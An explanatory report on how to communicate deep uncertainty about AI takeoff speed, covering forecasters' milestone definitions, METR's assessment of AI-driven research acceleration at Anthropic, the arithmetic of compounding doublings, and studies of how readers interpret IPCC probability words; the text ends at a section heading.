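# How to communicate deep uncertainty about AI takeoff speed

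## What is takeoff speed, and what makes an uncertainty deep?

Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to get from one stated milestone to a much higher one, for example from automating the work of programmers to far surpassing people at nearly every mental task. Forecasts range from months to decades, and some people expect no takeoff at all. Society could pass laws, retrain workers and correct its mistakes if takeoff lasted twenty years, but mostly couldn't if it lasted six months. This uncertainty is hard to express because forecasters disagree about the mechanism as well as the numbers, and there is no agreed way to calculate a figure.

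Takeoff speed differs from a timeline, which is the date at which AI reaches a milestone. "AI will write all of a company's code by 2029" is a claim about a timeline, while "Superintelligence will come two years after that" is a claim about takeoff speed. People easily confuse the two. The news report by Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, had a headline about a date (superintelligence perhaps "as soon as next year") above a summary line about a "runaway loop" in research, which is the mechanism of takeoff. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists several other events that people may be timing, including the first effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

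### How AI could speed up AI research

AI research is mental work. People think of experiments, write the code, run it on large computers and interpret the results. If AI takes over part of this work, research goes faster and produces better AI, which can take over more of it. Takeoff speed depends largely on whether each round of improvement takes less time than the one before.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is one detailed attempt to calculate this. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a fast takeoff. The model separates coding from "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the coding, more coding helps less and less, because the company runs short of computing power for its experiments. Better taste then becomes the main source of further speed. If AI's taste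 improves fast enough relative to how quickly new ideas get harder to find, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the last.

A little arithmetic gives a sense of how much hangs on this. Suppose the first doubling takes a year.

| Each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
| --- | --- |
| 70% as long | a little over 3 years |
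| the same time | 10 years |
| 20% longer | about 26 years |

The outer rows use real estimates. The ratio of about 70% comes from the group's older *AI 2027* model, and "20% longer" is the central case in the December 2025 model if only taste improved. In 38% of that model's simulations, the doublings sped up instead. The calculations above leave out growth in computing power, which shortens takeoff, and the eventual limits of intelligence, which would slow it.

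Timelines and takeoff speed may be linked. In the group's simulations, an early arrival tends to go with a fast takeoff because some of the same parameters influence both. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, doubted this in the same post. He reasoned that if the milestones come late, a vast amount of computing power will have accumulated by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. We therefore can't infer much about takeoff speed from an arrival date alone.

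### The milestones

Takeoff speed is measured between two endpoints. Many people use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything) as one of them, but they define it so differently that the AI Futures Project has mostly replaced it with narrower terms. This report uses four of those terms.

- Automated Coder (AC): AI so good at programming that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would part with all its human programmers before it gave up the AI. This definition follows Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.
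- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI that a company would prefer, with no human researchers left, to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, phrase it this way, and in November 2026 all of them expected it to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has it. The group's model translates this into a test: given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.
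- Superintelligence (ASI): AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, "much better" means that the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

People who agree on when each milestone will arrive can still give different takeoff lengths if they choose different endpoints. Someone who expects AC in 2028, SAR in 2029 and ASI in 2030 expects the takeoff to ASI to last two years measured from AC, or one year measured from SAR.

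### One date, three takeoffs

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) says she thinks much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from differing views on takeoff speed, now that many sceptics also expect AGI soon. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the classic definition of takeoff as the time from AGI to superintelligence, but Cotra finds both terms imprecise. People with the shortest timelines often have a weaker form of AGI in mind, so they measure takeoff from an earlier point and seem to expect a longer one than they would under a stricter definition.

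She proposes measuring takeoff by what happens in the physical world. The baseline is the average pace of progress over the past twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. If AI became able in 2028 to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the baseline pace, each calendar year then brought.

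On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then needs only months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the same feedback loop exists but has to include physical production, such as chip plants and factories, so the world takes years to become unrecognisable. Many sceptics expect no takeoff. They think AI will only speed up research modestly or keep it from stagnating. All three views are compatible with AI that can improve AI arriving in 2028.

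The yardstick lets us compare these views in a common unit. A sceptic's answer is close to one. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI could fit a century of technological progress into a few years; if "a few" means four, the answer is twenty-five. A country six months ahead in AI has a modest advantage if the answer is one, but, as Cotra points out, its advantage might be overwhelming if it can do centuries' worth of weapons research in those six months.

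Her measure would give a late warning. In her own account of the fast view, physical technology hardly changes while the software is improving explosively, so an observer who watched only batteries and rockets would notice the takeoff only after superintelligence existed. The milestone definition captures that earlier stage but is less informative about what ordinary people would see. A takeoff could be fast on one measure and slow on the other, so forecasters have to say which they mean.

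### Known odds, recorded odds and disputed models

The chance of rolling a four with a fair die is one in six. You can work this out from the shape of the die, without rolling it.

Tomorrow's rain is different. No symmetry supplies the odds, but meteorologists have long records of similar days, and by the next evening they know whether it rained. This lets other people check them. A forecaster is calibrated if things given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time: out of 200 days with a 30% forecast, it should rain on about 60. If it rains on 120, listeners can learn to read that forecaster's 30% as 60%. (Calibration isn't the whole of skill. Someone who announces the yearly average every morning may be perfectly calibrated and of no help to anyone with a picnic to plan. The word also applies to phrases: a calibrated "likely" is one to which somebody has assigned a fixed range of probability.)

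AI takeoff would happen once, so there is no record of past takeoffs from which to estimate probabilities. It also lacks the symmetry that lets us assign equal odds to each side of a die, and researchers dispute which model describes it. People call this deep uncertainty.

The idea dates to the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which also used the example of a die. Knight's example of recorded odds was fire insurance. Nobody can tell whether a given building will burn, but a company that insures thousands of buildings can treat the losses as a fixed cost. He contrasted these cases with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. That decision is so nearly unique that no record of similar cases can supply the odds. The manufacturer still forms an estimate and judges how far to trust it. Knight suggested calling measurable uncertainty "risk" and keeping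 the word "uncertainty" for the kind that can't be measured.

He did not think the boundary was sharp. Hardly any event lacks all basis for comparison, and even when an event is unique, one can look at how the same person's other judgments have turned out. For AI forecasters, a good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is some evidence of good judgment, but it is weaker evidence when the event is unlike anything they have forecast before.

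A rival tradition holds that none of this matters for decisions. The statistician Leonard Savage had shown that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if they had a probability for every event, including events unlike the roll of a die. Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, replied with situations in which many reasonable people knowingly break those rules. In one, an urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on the known urn, whether they win on red or on black. No probabilities fit both preferences, because together they imply that red and black each have less than an even chance in the unknown urn, and the two chances have to add up to one. Ellsberg's explanation was that people who distrust their own estimates lean towards caution and act as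 if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best guess, without actually expecting them.

Whether such people are making a mistake is still disputed, but takeoff forecasters don't have to take a side. They can hold a personal probability, bet on it, and still tell an audience that it is more like a guess about the unknown urn than a count of the known one.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), by a group at RAND, an American policy research institute, gives the definition now in use. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right models of the forces at work, the probabilities to put into those models, or how to value the outcomes.

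Takeoff clearly meets the condition about models. The AI Futures Project centres its calculation on research taste, while an earlier model by Davidson and Houlden relies mainly on trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance. People who hold Cotra's slow view want the feedback loop to include factories. Takeoff also meets the condition about probabilities. Kokotajlo sets the rate at which AI's taste improves at 3.0 on the model's scale, and his colleague Eli Lifland sets it at 2.1. Replying to a reader for the AI Futures Project, Lifland reported that making only this change to Kokotajlo's settings increases the time between AC and ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years. As for values, people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how to weigh longer lives and material abundance against new weapons.

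Of the three, the models are the biggest problem for a forecaster. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more, at that stage, than evidence about the parameters. His group's own forecasts support this, at least for timelines. Between April and December 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, and the group attributed this more to changes in the model than to new data. One change corrected an assumption the team had not noticed it was making, that software progress does not get harder as it goes on. A takeoff forecast can move by years because someone rechecks the equations, whereas a rain forecast usually improves gradually with new data.

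### Percentiles, median and mode

Forecasters usually report a spread of outcomes by its percentiles. Suppose someone runs a takeoff model 100 times with different plausible settings and records how long each run takes to get from AC to ASI. Ten runs take less than six months, fifty take less than four years, and ninety take less than thirty years. The 10th percentile is then six months and the 90th is thirty years. The 50th percentile, four years, is the median, the value with half the probability on each side. Suppose also that when the runs are rounded to whole years, one year comes up most often. That is the mode, the most likely value. "Most likely about a year" and "as likely as not within four years" are both true of these runs, but someone who hears only the first will expect a faster takeoff than someone who hears only the second.

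Gaps of this kind are normal in AI forecasting, because delays can stretch much further than progress can hurry. Lifland's overall timeline for AC in December 2025 had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. Five years separate the lower two figures and more than fifty separate the upper two. (His dates have since moved a good deal earlier.)

A model's percentiles also leave out the possibility that the model is wrong. They describe how the results vary while the model stays the same, so if it is wrong, all 100 runs share the error. Lifland tried to allow for this in his figures. The model alone gave him a median in late 2030, and he moved it later mainly because he suspected mistakes he could not name. That kind of adjustment is a judgment in Knight's sense, with no record to check it against.

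### False precision and dismissal

A forecaster can go wrong here in two opposite ways. One is false precision, which is stating a forecast more exactly than the evidence behind it allows:

> "Superintelligence will arrive fourteen months after AI automates coding."

What we know about takeoff doesn't support an estimate in months. Two colleagues using the same model differ by nine months over one parameter, and other researchers would not use that model.

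The other is dismissal, which is treating uncertainty about a possibility as a reason to disregard it:

> "Nobody knows how fast AI will take off, so there is no point in planning for it."

The first half of that sentence is fair, but the second half does not follow. It also relies on a forecast, because ignoring fast takeoff makes sense only if fast takeoff is very unlikely or if preparing for it would do no good. A person who doesn't know can't be confident of either. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* warns that when decision makers assume they know the future, they risk overconfidence and plans that are "brittle to surprise". This applies as much to someone who implicitly assumes that nothing will happen as to someone who predicts a date. Lempert and colleagues looked instead for policies that do reasonably well across many possible futures.

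The obvious fix for either failure tends to cause the other. Lifland would have hidden half a century of his own uncertainty if he had said only "2032", but many listeners would have taken "somewhere between 2027 and 2085" on its own to mean that nobody knows.

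## What do forecasters now say about takeoff, and why do their answers spread so widely?

Many recent takeoff forecasts are based on a single measurement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Several forecasters then moved their predicted dates earlier by years. Others still think a fast takeoff is unlikely, mainly because they doubt that the speed-up will keep producing further speed-ups.

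### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's team amounted to two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to make a model), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, but it did see their scores. That matters because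 a company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything that wasn't already public.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that a program or another model can grade. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous. METR added that it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It attached no probability to that range, though people have since quoted "1.3 to 3" as a confidence interval.

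Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (also reported in EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

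According to Brinsa, the interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its methods, for instance by changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from every developer gave a lower figure, 1.4. METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

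METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. Working twelve times faster also doesn't necessarily speed up research by that much, because people may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

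METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model without human help, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. The redactions cover details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment about whether anything is likely to stop the acceleration. METR acknowledged that this reliance was greater than it would have liked. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's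 work.

The direction of the finding seems fairly reliable. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) did object to how Anthropic had worded its own estimate in August.) The size of the effect is much less certain, and so is how far it extends to messy work with no clear answer to grade.

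### From a doubled pace to a date

METR measured how fast one company was going in one month. To forecast takeoff from that measurement, you need a theory of what produced the speed and whether it will increase.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, tries this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She notes that progress comes from more training compute and better software. Compute kept growing at roughly its old rate, so software progress must have sped up by more than total progress did. If each source used to supply half of the progress, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration came from AI, Cotra puts the increase at two to three times.

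Software progress needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, using a standard formula from economics (Cobb-Douglas) in which progress is proportional to the square root of each input. If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. AI that sped up progress by that much would be making researchers four to nine times as productive.

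Finally, she argues that faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Labour therefore has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, and by now the boost may need to be around tenfold.

Cotra calls the figure very uncertain but notes that it fits well with the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. This match is weak support for her figure, because the staff figure comes from emoji votes and hers depends heavily on an assumed formula. If labour counted for two-thirds of research output rather than half, tripling output would take about five times the labour instead of nine.

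More importantly, her last step can support either side. If AI's contribution keeps growing faster than ideas get harder to find, the acceleration compounds, and the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If it doesn't, progress settles at a higher speed or slows again.

The AI Futures Project had published new forecasts less than three months before METR's assessment. These were the three authors' dates for an Automated Coder (AC) in Lifland and colleagues' August update, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can:

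| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three nearly agreed on how soon AC could plausibly come and were forty years apart on how late.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. (One way to take 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, which is about 1.74.) In their August model, the probability of an AI speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three.

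A result that had less than a 4% chance under a model doesn't prove the model wrong, but it should lower confidence in it. The team looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusions. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI). Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been warning for some time that things were moving fast.

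The November forecasters all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work, arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, had previously given SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029.

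They used several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives SAR in July or September 2027, depending on whether one allows for parameter uncertainty. Extending the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's own graph of how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027. The team also kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate for November, which moved the median to February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May moved the median later again, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months was slower than in most of the runs they had kept.

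These dates fall within about a year and a half of each other, but that agreement offers limited reassurance because most of the methods start from data about one company, and several rely on the same METR estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, many of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

Other people have changed their views as well. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. By mid-November, he expected it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027, and *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) explains why. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, whose essay *Takeoff speeds* had argued that takeoff would be slow, now thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon.

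### How likely is a fast takeoff?

The November forecast is mostly about dates, but it implies something about takeoff speed. SAR had not arrived when the team published on 10 November 2026. If TED-AI comes only after SAR, then TED-AI arriving before 2028 would mean a gap of less than fourteen months between them. Each forecaster therefore gives at least a 35% chance to a gap that short.

In December 2025, Lifland of the AI Futures Project put a 30% chance on the longer stretch from AC to superintelligence (ASI) taking less than one year, and a 60% chance on it taking less than three. His model alone had given 26% and 43%. He raised the second figure substantially because the model left out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which take longer to build up than software gains but could still matter within three years. He also thought that mistakes he hadn't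 noticed would probably make takeoff slower than the model implied, but he considered the reasons to expect a faster takeoff stronger.

Those numbers are a year old. They predate METR's assessment and an August 2026 change to the model that pushes the other way. The team began to account for a company having to train a new AI model before it benefits from a software improvement, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Kokotajlo had warned in December that he didn't trust the model much for timelines and trusted it even less for takeoff speeds.

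Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much more doubtful about a fast takeoff. He discussed it with Kokotajlo on a podcast in late November, after METR's assessment. Patel (2026), the host, says in his summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10 to 20% over the next three years.

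Erdil doubts there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding much better ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data. Each gain would make the next one easier, until the world got perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence for a loop that strong is too thin to give it high odds. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He thinks present weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn something, would disappear fairly quickly after full automation.

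A gap between 20% and 50% can come from fairly ordinary disagreements. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance that AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2028, and a 65% chance that progress then explodes in time. That makes 52%. Someone who halves both numbers gets 13%. (These inputs are made up, and neither man has broken his forecast down this way.)

Well-informed people differ by about a factor of two on the first step. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the same date at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%, and warns that such guesses are "pretty reflectively unstable".

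Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which is consistent with his 20%. He thinks a fast takeoff within a few years is a real possibility, but a much slower course is more likely. Patel was struck by how much the two agreed on, including that either probability is high enough that society needs a plan.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam makes a more sceptical case. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but he denies that this feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. He estimates from the best current data that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to do so, let alone to produce runaway growth. He argues that progress gets harder over time, that keeping up the pace has taken exponentially growing resources, and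 that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

Naam also argued that there was no sign of a runaway acceleration. He published on 27 September, less than six weeks before METR released data on unreleased models that weakens this point considerably. The data does much less to weaken his argument about diminishing returns, which has the same logic as the last step in Cotra's calculation. AI's help can double a company's pace but then grow too slowly to increase it further. Naam also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

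### How a small difference becomes decades

Much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Naam is about how long each doubling of AI's capabilities takes compared with the one before. Progress keeps accelerating only if this ratio, b, is below 1.

Suppose again that the first doubling takes 12 months. The second takes 12 × b months, the third 12 × b², and so on. Ten doublings, which multiply capability by about a thousand, take

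12 × (1 + b + b² + … + b⁹) = 12 × (1 − b¹⁰) / (1 − b) months,

provided b isn't exactly 1. With b = 0.7, b¹⁰ is about 0.028, and the total is 12 × 0.972 / 0.3, or about 39 months. The same sum gives the 10 years and 26 years found earlier for b = 1 and b = 1.2.

It helps to look at what happens along the way:

| b | After 2 doublings | After 5 doublings | After 10 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
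| 0.7 | 20 months | 33 months | 39 months |
| 0.9 | 23 months | 49 months | 6.5 years |
| 1 | 24 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 25 months | 6.1 years | 16 years |
| 1.2 | 26 months | 7.4 years | 26 years |

The fastest and slowest of these worlds are only six months apart after two doublings, but almost twenty-three years apart after ten. Someone living through the second doubling would have to measure the pace of progress very precisely to tell which world they were in, but METR's interval for Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Values of 0.9 and 1.1 would be hard to tell apart with data like that, yet they give takeoffs of six and a half and sixteen years, respectively.

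When b is below 1, the first few doublings take most of the time. At 0.7, the last five together take less than six months, and even an endless series would finish in 40 months, though in reality some limit would intervene. When b is 1.2, the tenth doubling alone takes more than five years.

METR's finding bears only indirectly on b. If AI doubled Anthropic's speed once and the new pace then held steady, doublings would take half as long as before, but b would return to 1. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising. According to Brinsa, the scores of Anthropic's newest internal models fit a permanently steeper trend better than a single leap, which is evidence that the higher speed will last. This does not settle whether the speed will keep increasing, a question the redacted material on bottlenecks would help answer.

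Estimates of b vary widely even within one team's framework. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, the median b was 1.2 if only research taste improved, but b was below 1 in 38% of runs and below 0.7 in 17%. By the formula above, ten doublings would take ten years or more in 62% of the runs and less than 39 months in 17%.

Lifland nevertheless gave a 60% chance to ASI within three years of AC, because the formula leaves out a lot. Growth in computing power would shorten the doublings, as would automating coding, chip design and chip production. The first doubling might also take much less than a year. If it took three months, the 26 years would shrink to six and a half. ASI may need fewer than ten doublings, or more. The time needed to train new models, however, would slow takeoff. The value of b could also change, so that progress speeds up for several doublings and then dies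 away. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, outcomes ranged from reaching ASI a few months after SAR to an explosion that died away, after which further progress depended on more computing power.

### An older survey, and the effect of the question

Forecasts also differ because people answer different questions. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project summarised, the median date for AGI was 2047 if AGI meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 if it meant machines that could do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

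The survey also found that researchers gave very different forecasts depending on whether they were given a year and asked for a probability, or given a probability and asked for a year. The AI Futures Project took this as a sign that most of them had not thought much about the subject. Some forecasters now expect AI to match top experts before 2028, and both formats are still in use. Clark gave a probability for the end of 2028, while Lifland gave the years for his 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Some of the difference between two such forecasts may come from how each person framed the question.

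## How do people read words such as "likely" and "unlikely"?

Most people hear forecasts in words such as "likely", even if forecasters work in percentiles. People give these words very different meanings, often without noticing. In the experiments described here, most of which used sentences about climate change, readers took the words as less extreme than the writers meant, and two phrases for the same odds could leave opposite impressions.

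In 1951, Sherman Kent's office at the Central Intelligence Agency wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

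Sherman Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* proposed fixed numerical meanings for expressions of probability. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, disliked fixing the meanings of words this way. But organisations such as NATO and the European Food Safety Authority now have their own tables, and psychologists have studied the one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change especially closely.

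### The IPCC's likelihood scale

It belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC gives its authors seven phrases for how probable an outcome is, along with a separate scale for how good the evidence is. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, list the ranges:

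| Phrase | Meaning | Opposite phrase | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | at least 66% | Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very likely | at least 90% | Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Virtually certain | at least 99% | Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

The seventh phrase, "about as likely as not", covers the middle, from 33% to 66%. The IPCC's ranges for the other terms overlap, so a 99% chance counts as "likely", "very likely" and "virtually certain". In ordinary speech, someone who calls something "likely" implies that they wouldn't call it "virtually certain", but the IPCC's definition of "likely" doesn't rule that out.

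For takeoff, vague probability words cause more confusion when the probabilities are low. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of an Automated Coder. A sceptic might give it 1%. Both could say "A takeoff within a year is unlikely", even though Lifland's probability is thirty times the sceptic's.

### Readings drift towards 50%

The psychologist David Budescu has spent years testing whether readers understand the scale. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes the first of these experiments, in which 223 people from a university community in Illinois read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

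Some people saw only the words. Others could open the IPCC's table whenever they liked. The rest saw a range printed beside each word, either the official range or a narrower one inside it. These were the median best estimates:

| Phrase | IPCC range | No range in the sentence | Range in the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
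| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a printed range, participants' median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same. Individual answers also varied widely. A quarter of the participants put "very likely" below 70%, although the IPCC defines it as 90% or more. Access to the table helped only a little. Among people who could open it, just 6% gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%.

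Printing the numerical range in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%. But many people who saw "very unlikely" with "less than 10%" beside it still answered 17% or more.

The figures for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may be too high. To get equal numbers of each phrase, the researchers rewrote four sentences, including all three that used "unlikely", and most of the rewritten sentences contain double negatives. In one, it is "unlikely" that tropical cyclones "will not become more intense". Readers who miss one of the negatives will give a high number, which raises the results. However, Budescu and his co-authors found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, and the "very unlikely" group included a sentence without a double negative, about an abrupt change in ocean circulation.

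People also responded to the width of the printed range. The gap between their own lowest and highest values for "very likely" was typically 23 points with the official range and 11 with the narrower one. A narrower range is useful if it reflects good evidence, but readers will take its precision at face value even if it doesn't.

A much larger study followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. As Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes it, participants read eight IPCC sentences. One group had the sentences as published, along with the IPCC's table. The other saw the range next to the phrase every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people's readings were closer to 50% than the authors had intended. The share of estimates that fell within the IPCC's range was:

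| Phrase | Word, with the table supplied separately | Word and range together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

Printing the range roughly doubled agreement for the two extreme phrases, but on average six in ten estimates still fell outside it. According to a summary from Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of people took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

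One possible reason so many people disagree with a number printed in front of them is that they answer partly with their own opinion, even when asked what the authors meant. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota report that two of Budescu's studies, the 2014 one and a nationally representative American survey from 2012, found some support for this. People who believed more strongly in climate change read higher probabilities into predictions of it. But the 2009 experiment found no consistent pattern, and neither did Juanchich's team when it tested 394 people in the United States and Britain.

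Estimates in that test also matched the IPCC's ranges much more often. Participants could open the table of ranges with a click, and 65% of the American estimates for "very unlikely" and 44% of the British ones fell within the range, compared with 16% in the multinational study. The sentences and participants differed between the studies, so 27% and 40% are best treated as results from one large study rather than general rates, and the size of the error is less certain than its direction.

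Another remedy is to move the cut-offs to where people already put them. Budescu and other colleagues based new cut-offs on what Americans said they meant by the four phrases in daily life, then applied them to the British and Australian answers. Agreement rose from 26% to around 40%, a gain about as large as the one from printing the ranges. But the new cut-offs make the extreme phrases broader, so a forecaster who wants to distinguish a 3% chance from a 15% chance would need numbers even more.

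### The same odds, opposite impressions

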